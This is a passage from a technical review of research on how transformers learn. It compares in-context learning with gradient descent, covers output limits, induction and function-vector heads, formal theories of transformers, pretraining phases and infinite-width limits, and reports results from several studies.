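*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a study by Dai and colleagues (2023) that had reported similarities between the effects of prompting and fine-tuning in real language models. It measured whether prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention outputs of a model with 1.3 billion weights in the same direction. The average cosine similarity over five datasets was 0.09, the same as for an untrained model, which cannot learn from examples. For changes in attention scores, the average was 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, so the untrained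 baseline does not explain all of that similarity.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning adjusts each layer using signals from later layers, while a layer processing a prompt receives information only from earlier ones. When they let each layer learn from its own prediction instead, the average similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17 over six datasets, which is still low.

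The original regression result still holds despite these criticisms. A layer of linear attention trained on regression prompts learns to take a gradient step on an implicit linear rule. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that training can reach this solution, so the objection to hand-built weights does not apply in this case. Von Oswald and colleagues found that softmax attention and normalisation weakened the match with gradient descent, but speculated that the resulting loss of performance would be negligible in deep, wide transformers.

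A newer defence covers softmax attention and MLPs. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the context has exactly the same effect on a block's output as a change to the MLP's weights. Let $a$ be the attention output without the context, $a'$ the output with it, and $W$ the MLP's first weight matrix. Leaving out the residual connection, which they treat separately, the equivalent change is

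$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

because $(W+\Delta W)a=Wa'$. For example, if $W$ is the identity matrix, $a=(1,0)$ and $a'=(1,2)$, then $\Delta W$ has a single nonzero entry, a 2 that turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,2)$. Each additional token in the prompt changes $\Delta W$ a little, and one can write these changes as steps of gradient descent.

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of additive weight changes can be written as gradient descent if the loss for each step is chosen to fit. The equivalence also holds for random weights and for prompts that contain no task, so it cannot show that a model is learning. In their experiments, the implicit weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning, but the models were again transformers trained on linear regression.

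### A missing part: limits on what the model can output

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's linear layer can handle hidden rules far from those in its training data. Multiplying every output in the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) by ten raises the prediction for the query 4 from 12 to 120, which is correct.

In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) tested whether ordinary softmax transformers can do the same. They trained more than 30 small models, with 1 to 18 layers, to continue sequences of inputs $x$ and outputs $ax+b$. In the main experiment, $a$, $b$ and $x$ came from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At test time, they increased the standard deviation of $a$ and $b$. The table gives the average squared error.

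| Model or method | Standard deviation 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.1 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 153.2 |
| 3 layers, 4 heads | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 100.4 |
| 18 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Average of the three nearest examples | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Always predicting zero | 2.2 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 |

Larger models did better, but at a standard deviation of 10 even the largest did much worse than simply averaging the three nearest examples.

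The errors grew because each model's predictions stayed within fixed limits. When $a$, $b$ and $x$ lay between −5 and 5 in training, the largest possible output was $5\cdot5+5=30$. Given examples of the rule $9x$, the largest model trained this way predicted accurately until the correct output reached about 30, then kept predicting about 30 for somewhat larger inputs. Attention-only models had limits too, so the MLP isn't the cause.

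*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the limits on predictions to the normalisation step before the output. Without its trainable gain and offset, this step gives a vector of 64 entries a length of 8. If the output weights form a vector of length 4, no prediction can exceed 32 in size, however large the numbers in the prompt. A model with this step therefore cannot learn a non-constant linear function over an unlimited range. The theorem explains why limits exist, but not why predictions settle at particular values.

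Elhage and colleagues called leaving out normalisation a superficial change because neighbouring weights can absorb all of normalisation except a variable scaling factor. That factor matters in this task because dividing by it removes information about the size of the answer.

Naim and colleagues conclude that their models do not use linear regression, because regression on noise-free data would recover $a$ and $b$ exactly and work at any scale. But a model could fit the right line internally and still be unable to output a large number. So the limits show that the linear layer's extrapolation does not carry over, but they do not show which method the models use within those limits. Training on a wider range of values raised the limits but made the models less precise on small numbers.

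Restoring softmax attention exposed a milder mismatch. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, extended the linear-attention theory to prompts whose examples resemble their neighbours, as words in a text do. When the query is independent of the examples, a prompt of $N$ correlated examples is worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k+\rho}\,N$$

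independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in the outputs. To find $k$, one adds up each example's squared correlations with every example in the prompt, including itself, and averages the sums. Suppose neighbouring examples have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. In a long prompt, $k$ is then about 1.67, so without noise 100 examples are worth about 60.

This prediction also held approximately for softmax attention, but when the query resembled the examples just before it, softmax attention improved far more than the linear theory predicted. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax attention can concentrate on the most informative examples for each query, whereas linear attention compresses the prompt into a few averages.

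### Missing scale: induction heads and function vectors

Induction heads are the best-known finding from small models, but they may not explain how large models learn a task from a few examples. The main alternative explanation is function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding that output to a model's activations can make the model do the task without any useful examples in the prompt.

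Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model prompts with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's score. They then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

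In the initial comparison, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads but less than disabling function-vector heads. However, heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, and some heads rank high on both. When the researchers kept the top 2% of function-vector heads active, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy no more than disabling random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads active still lowered accuracy considerably. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

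Model size only partly explains why the finding about induction heads fails to carry over. Olsson and colleagues measured how far the loss falls over the course of a text, rather than accuracy on a task with examples. Measured by this fall in loss, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though less clearly as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt consider the difference in measurement the main reason for the conflicting conclusions.

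The way the heads develop gives the small-model account some support. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no heads made the reverse transition. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Function-vector heads might instead combine induction with something else, but then heads with low induction scores should matter less than they do.

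Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by changing the training. They trained a billion-weight model on ordinary text, but excluded from the loss every token that completed a repeated pair. If "Mrs Dursley" occurred twice in a passage, the second "Dursley" did not count. This removed 31.7% of the tokens and much of the incentive to copy. They then tested the model on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after examples with other countries.

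| Measure | Ordinary training | Repeated pairs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with an induction-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example shares the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Excluding the same number of tokens at random left copying almost intact, at 93.5%, so the reduced training signal does not explain the result. Function-vector heads still formed, and the ability to do the 34 tasks appeared at about the same time in both models. These abilities therefore do not require many induction heads to appear suddenly. Weak induction could still help, since the altered training reduced matching without eliminating it.

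When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the loss measure using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. Induction heads still explain the jump well, but the jump mostly reflects copying. Olsson and colleagues had described their examples of more abstract behaviour in large models as only suggestive evidence about in-context learning in general.

### Existence mistaken for learnability: seven theories of transformers

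A proof that a transformer can solve a task does not show that training will find the solution. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven general theories of transformers with experiments on 19 tasks. Six of the theories describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, and only one, Sensitivity, concerns learning. The comparison therefore does not test the equations for training dynamics in earlier sections.

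The researchers worked out which tasks each theory implies are easy and which are hard. In the main experiment, they trained transformers with four layers and four heads on inputs of up to 256 items. They counted a task as easy if any run reached 90% accuracy at the largest size, usually after correcting for guessing.

| Theory | How it represents a transformer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
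| C-RASP | Heads count or average over earlier tokens, but cannot choose among them by content | 16 of 19 |
| Star-free | Each head attends to exactly one token, and information flows only forwards | 15 of 19 |
| AC⁰ | Each head attends to exactly one token, as in a shallow circuit of simple logic gates | 12 of 19 |
| BAPO | Only a little information can pass from the start of a text to the rest | 12 of 19 |
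| TC⁰ | A shallow circuit that can also count | 10 of 19 |
| MPC | Computers that exchange limited messages but compute without limit | 10 of 19 |
| Sensitivity | A task is hard to learn if changing one input item often changes the answer | 6 of 9 |

No theory fitted all the results. The transformers failed on 11 tasks, so predicting that every task was hard would have been more accurate than the predictions from TC⁰ or MPC. Across all the theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones.

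Some of the wrong predictions arise because a formal model leaves out something transformers can do. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO cannot represent a head that averages over many tokens, so they predict that transformers will struggle to tell which of two symbols is more common. The trained transformers learned this task at every size. C-RASP can represent averaging but not attention that depends on content, so it predicts that even a simple induction task is hard, although the transformers learned it.

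Other errors come from assuming that training will find a solution because one exists. In the parity task, a model must tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity counts as easy under TC⁰, MPC and BAPO, but the transformers failed to fit even their training examples. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 examples, training accuracy was between 50% and 59%. Parity correctly counts as hard under star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP, but the reason they give is a limit on what a transformer can represent, while the low training accuracy points to a problem with learning.

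In another task, the transformers failed to learn to tell whether a network contained a particular connection. They succeeded when training gave them feedback on every connection instead of only on the final answer. In induction tasks, the transformers learned to follow one link from a token to what came after it. They learned to follow two links in turn only with the shortest inputs and never learned to follow three, although five of the theories classify all three versions as easy.

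Defenders of these theories can reply that their theorems remain true. TC⁰, for instance, is an upper limit on what transformers can compute, so calling a task "easy" means only that the theory does not rule it out. One failed experiment also doesn't prove that a task is unlearnable. The transformers failed to add long binary numbers, but earlier researchers had taught transformers addition by adapting the positional encodings.

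Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained language models on inputs of up to 128 items, without step-by-step reasoning. At the largest input size, these models could find a connection in a network, which the small transformers had failed to learn. But they could not reliably identify the more common symbol or look up an item by its position, which the small transformers had learned. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most tasks. The researchers conclude that a theory of language models must cover their data and training methods as well as their architecture.

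## What other ways are there to study how transformers learn?

Researchers can also study how transformers learn without removing any parts. They can test hypotheses on a trained language model, track a model through pretraining, analyze the full architecture as its size goes to infinity, or train small but complete models on data they control.

### Starting from the trained model

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, asks how much theories based on simplified data, architectures or training settings can reveal about real models. The proposed alternative is to form a hypothesis about a trained model and test it on that same model, so the result doesn't have to carry over from a toy. (Boix-Adsera also co-wrote Simon and colleagues' defence of solvable models, so the two approaches are not rival camps.)

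One hypothesis is that the MLPs in ordinary language models behave roughly like a mixture of experts, a layer of many small MLPs, only a few of which are active for any given input. It is based on earlier evidence that the vectors inside language models are sparse, meaning each is roughly a combination of a few directions from a large collection.

Suppose a layer has to copy its input, and every input is one of 1,000 vectors at right angles to one another. An ordinary MLP needs at least 1,000 hidden units, because its outputs have to span 1,000 dimensions. A mixture of 1,000 one-unit experts can copy the same inputs with only one active unit. Gaussian inputs lack this structure, and Boix-Adsera proved that a mixture copies them poorly if it has fewer than half as many active units as the input has entries, unless the number of possible combinations of experts is exponentially large.

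To test the hypothesis, Boix-Adsera took the middle MLP from each of three language models with 70 to 410 million weights. Running Wikipedia text through the layers below each MLP gave about 4 million input vectors. Boix-Adsera trained small MLPs and mixtures of up to 100,000 one-unit experts to imitate the original MLP's outputs. For the two larger models, some mixtures matched an ordinary MLP with eight times as many active units. With Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance in place of the real inputs, the mixtures had almost no advantage.

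The mixtures had far more units in total than the MLPs they were compared with, but this cannot explain their success, because the extra units did not help on Gaussian inputs. The control also shows a risk in assuming Gaussian inputs, as theorists often do. A theory of the MLP based on that assumption would miss this structure even if it did not simplify the architecture.

The method describes what a layer computes at the end of training, but not how gradient descent produced that computation. A good imitation may also work differently inside from the original.

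### Watching full pretraining

Public checkpoints let researchers follow complete language models through training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. It compares the probability each model gave to a word with simple statistics of the training text, such as the word's overall frequency and its frequency after the preceding one to four words. After "once upon a", for example, overall frequency favours words like "the", two-word patterns favour words that often follow "a", and longer patterns favour "time".

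In every model, the predictions first came to resemble overall word frequencies, then two-word patterns, then longer ones. As the predictions came to resemble longer patterns, they resembled shorter ones less, especially in larger models. Three statistics (a word's frequency, its five-word pattern and its similarity in meaning to the context) together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities at the peak, and always at least half after the first 128 steps.

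Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order. Mamba and RWKV summarise earlier text in a memory of fixed size instead of attending to it. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities from any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93. The researchers suggest that the task of predicting the next word shapes these phases more than the architecture does. If so, an explanation that depends on the details of softmax attention is too narrow. However, the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

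Studies like this observe a model through its outputs, which also depend on the unembedding matrix. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters for working out when a model learned something. Suppose the final vector for "The keys to the cabinet" is $(1,2)$, and the unembedding row for "are" minus the row for "is" is $(1,-1)$. The dot product of these two vectors, $1-2=-1$, is the score for "are" minus the score for "is", so "is" scores higher. If training changes the difference between the rows to $(1,1)$, the dot product becomes 3 and "are" scores higher, although the final vector is the same.

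The researchers therefore compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property directly from the model's vectors. In a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, the probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512 of 143,000, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The Pythia models' unembedding matrices reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600. In OLMo-2, another language model, the largest change also came early, but the evidence for a distinct window was not statistically significant.

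This seems to conflict with the small-model finding that the output layer learns first, but both may be true. An output layer that has learned only word frequencies may already pass a useful signal back to the rest of the network, long before it can distinguish "is" from "are". A probe can also detect information that the model does not yet use.

To test cause and effect, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. Raising that rate from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value moved the typical peak of the matrix's features from step 128 to step 32. The outputs also caught up with the probe sooner, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06. They ran each setting only once. The effect could also be weaker in larger models, because the unembedding held about 42% of the weights in this experiment,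 compared with about 10% in the Pythia model with a billion weights.

Researchers can use public checkpoints to see what happens in a real model, but they can't choose the model's data or training settings. He et al. had to train their own small models to find out what the output layer's learning rate does.

### Measuring stages without solving the equations

Researchers can also train a small model and measure how it develops, without deriving formulas for it. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They studied a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million weights, and a transformer with MLPs and about 50,000 weights that was trained on in-context regression.

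Their main measurement is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which describes how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss. Near a minimum, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. If the loss is $a^2+b^2$, these settings form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is only $a^2$, they form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The earlier two-weight model with loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$ also has $\lambda=\tfrac12$ at its minimum, because $a$ and $b$ can move along the curve $ab=1$ at no cost.

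Nobody can calculate this volume for a transformer, so the researchers sampled weights near each checkpoint and measured how much the loss rose on average. They marked a new stage wherever the curve of estimated coefficients levelled off. This divided the language model's training into five stages. The model learned two-word patterns in the first and longer common phrases in the second. Heads that attend to the previous token formed in the third, and induction heads in the fourth. The regression model first learned to give the best answer possible without using the context, then learned to use the examples, and later specialised in the kind of prompts it was trained on.

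Like Elhage and colleagues, Hoogland and colleagues could keep standard attention, but they cannot predict when a stage will begin because they have no solved equations for training. The theory behind their method is about Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. It also strictly defines the coefficient only at a minimum, but they estimated it throughout training. Their evidence for a link is that changes in the coefficient coincided with changes in the model.

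### Taking the size to infinity

A very large network can be easier to describe than a small one because averages over enough weights hardly fluctuate, even though individual weights remain unpredictable. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) uses this to derive equations for training transformers with softmax attention, MLPs, normalisation and residual connections. This approach avoids the most obvious objection to simplified models, which is that they leave out such parts.

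Results about infinitely large transformers depend on which dimension grows. If the keys and queries become infinitely long, stable training with stochastic gradient descent requires dividing their dot product by their length $N$ instead of the usual $\sqrt N$. For example, a random key and query with 64 entries of typical size 1 have a dot product of about 8. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ gives a score of about 1, while dividing by 64 gives about 0.125. With 6,400 entries, dividing by $N$ gives only about 0.0125. In the infinite limit, the initial random differences between heads therefore vanish, and all heads in a layer train identically.

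In this limit, a transformer with many heads behaves like one with a single head, which is an argument for studying single-head models. In vision transformers with 16 heads, the differences between trained heads shrank as the heads became wider under the new rule. They did not shrink under the usual rule, so the argument does not extend to ordinary transformers.

If the number of heads grows while their width stays fixed, the heads remain different from one another. The theory then describes a distribution of heads, and the model's output becomes predictable even though each head is random. Early in training, the squared difference between a finite model's outputs and the infinite-head limit was roughly inversely proportional to the number of heads. Later in training, adding heads reduced the difference more slowly.

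Researchers who study the infinite-depth limit must also choose how quickly each layer's contribution shrinks as layers are added, since the sum would otherwise grow without bound. If they divide each contribution by the square root of the number of layers, the weights inside each attention layer and MLP effectively stop learning in the limit. If they divide by the number of layers, those weights do learn, but the initial network has less structure and trains more slowly at first.

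Solving the limiting equations for realistic cases takes so much computation that Bordelon and colleagues mostly trained large networks and checked whether they approached a common behaviour. They used the average output of their widest models to approximate the limit of infinitely many heads. The exact theory covers stochastic gradient descent but not Adam, and it holds the number of training steps fixed as the model grows. In practice, developers train larger models for longer, which can make the effects of finite size important.

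Newer work bounds those effects. *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) bounds, over a fixed training time, the difference between a model with a finite number of heads and the limit. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) shows that when heads are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the error in the token vectors shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln H/H}$, where $H$ is the number of heads. Going from 16 heads to 1,024 reduces this bound only about fivefold. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) combines both limits by giving every layer its own distribution of heads.

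### Complete small models on controlled data

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, keeps the full architecture but replaces natural text with synthetic tasks, because results from training on natural text can be noisy. For models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a typical size for academic studies, changing the random seed can move benchmark scores by two to four percentage points, which is enough to hide a real improvement.

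Five tasks each isolate one skill. One requires the model to follow several links through a shuffled list without writing down the steps, and another requires it to memorise invented biographies. Because the training data contain plenty of examples at every level of difficulty, models with fewer than 100 million weights can learn skills that much larger models fail to learn from web text.

These experiments led to Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it:

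$$x_i'=x_i+w_0\odot x_i+w_1\odot x_{i-1}+w_2\odot x_{i-2}+w_3\odot x_{i-3}.$$

Here the $w$'s are trainable vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In "Ada Byron", the vector for "Byron" receives information about "Ada" without attention. Olsson and colleagues had used a similar shortcut to let one-layer models form induction heads. On the synthetic tasks, transformers with Canon layers could follow two to four times as many links.

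At academic scale, the benefit was mostly indistinguishable from noise. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tested for it in models trained on a trillion tokens. The table gives their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving.

| Weights | Standard transformer | With Canon layers | Training tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 44.5% | 47.0% | 25% |
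| 3 billion | 53.2% | 56.1% | 32% |
| 8 billion | 60.6% | 62.4% | 28% |

The last column shows how much less text the altered model needed to match the standard one's final accuracy. The altered models also used less of the standard positional encoding, so the gain comes from both changes together. The small experiments correctly predicted the direction of the gain, but not its size. One synthetic run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 40,000 for a model with 8 billion weights.

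Allen-Zhu also used the larger models to test linear attention in complete language models. The test stated five people's birth years among 2,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked for one of them. At 8 billion weights, the transformers were right more than 97% of the time, while the best model built from linear attention or a similar recurrent layer reached 68%. But the linear-attention and recurrent models matched or beat the standard transformer on most of the average scores for knowledge and common sense.

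Synthetic training measures how readily an architecture learns a skill from examples, not whether ordinary pretraining will teach it. Small transformers with Canon layers learned to follow several links almost perfectly in synthetic training. But after training on web text, only the transformers with 8 billion weights clearly beat guessing on a question about birth years that required two links, with about 50% accuracy against 33%. Synthetic training also doesn't provide equations to explain why one architecture learns faster, and its conclusions depend on the choice of tasks.

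### In what order do models learn the statistics of text?

Hoogland and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues both found that language models learn short patterns before long ones. Hoogland and colleagues studied a two-layer model, whose missing MLPs or small size could have caused this order. That is unlikely, because Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion weights and in architectures without attention. Their checkpoint study cannot show what changes inside the network, but Hoogland and colleagues also tracked individual heads and found that the induction circuit formed after the model had learned common phrases.

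The studies differ in some details. Michaelov and colleagues found an initial phase dominated by single-word frequencies, whereas in Hoogland and colleagues' first stage the model learns two-word patterns. That stage may include a brief period of learning single-word frequencies that they did not treat as a separate stage.

The results of He and colleagues cast more doubt on the dates than on the order. Both studies used a model's outputs to infer when it had learned two-word patterns, so if the unembedding matrix learned slowly, the model may have learned the patterns earlier than it appeared to. The date for induction heads is less affected, because researchers can see where a head attends without using the unembedding matrix. For the earlier patterns, they could train probes on the same checkpoints to check whether the information was present before it appeared in the outputs.
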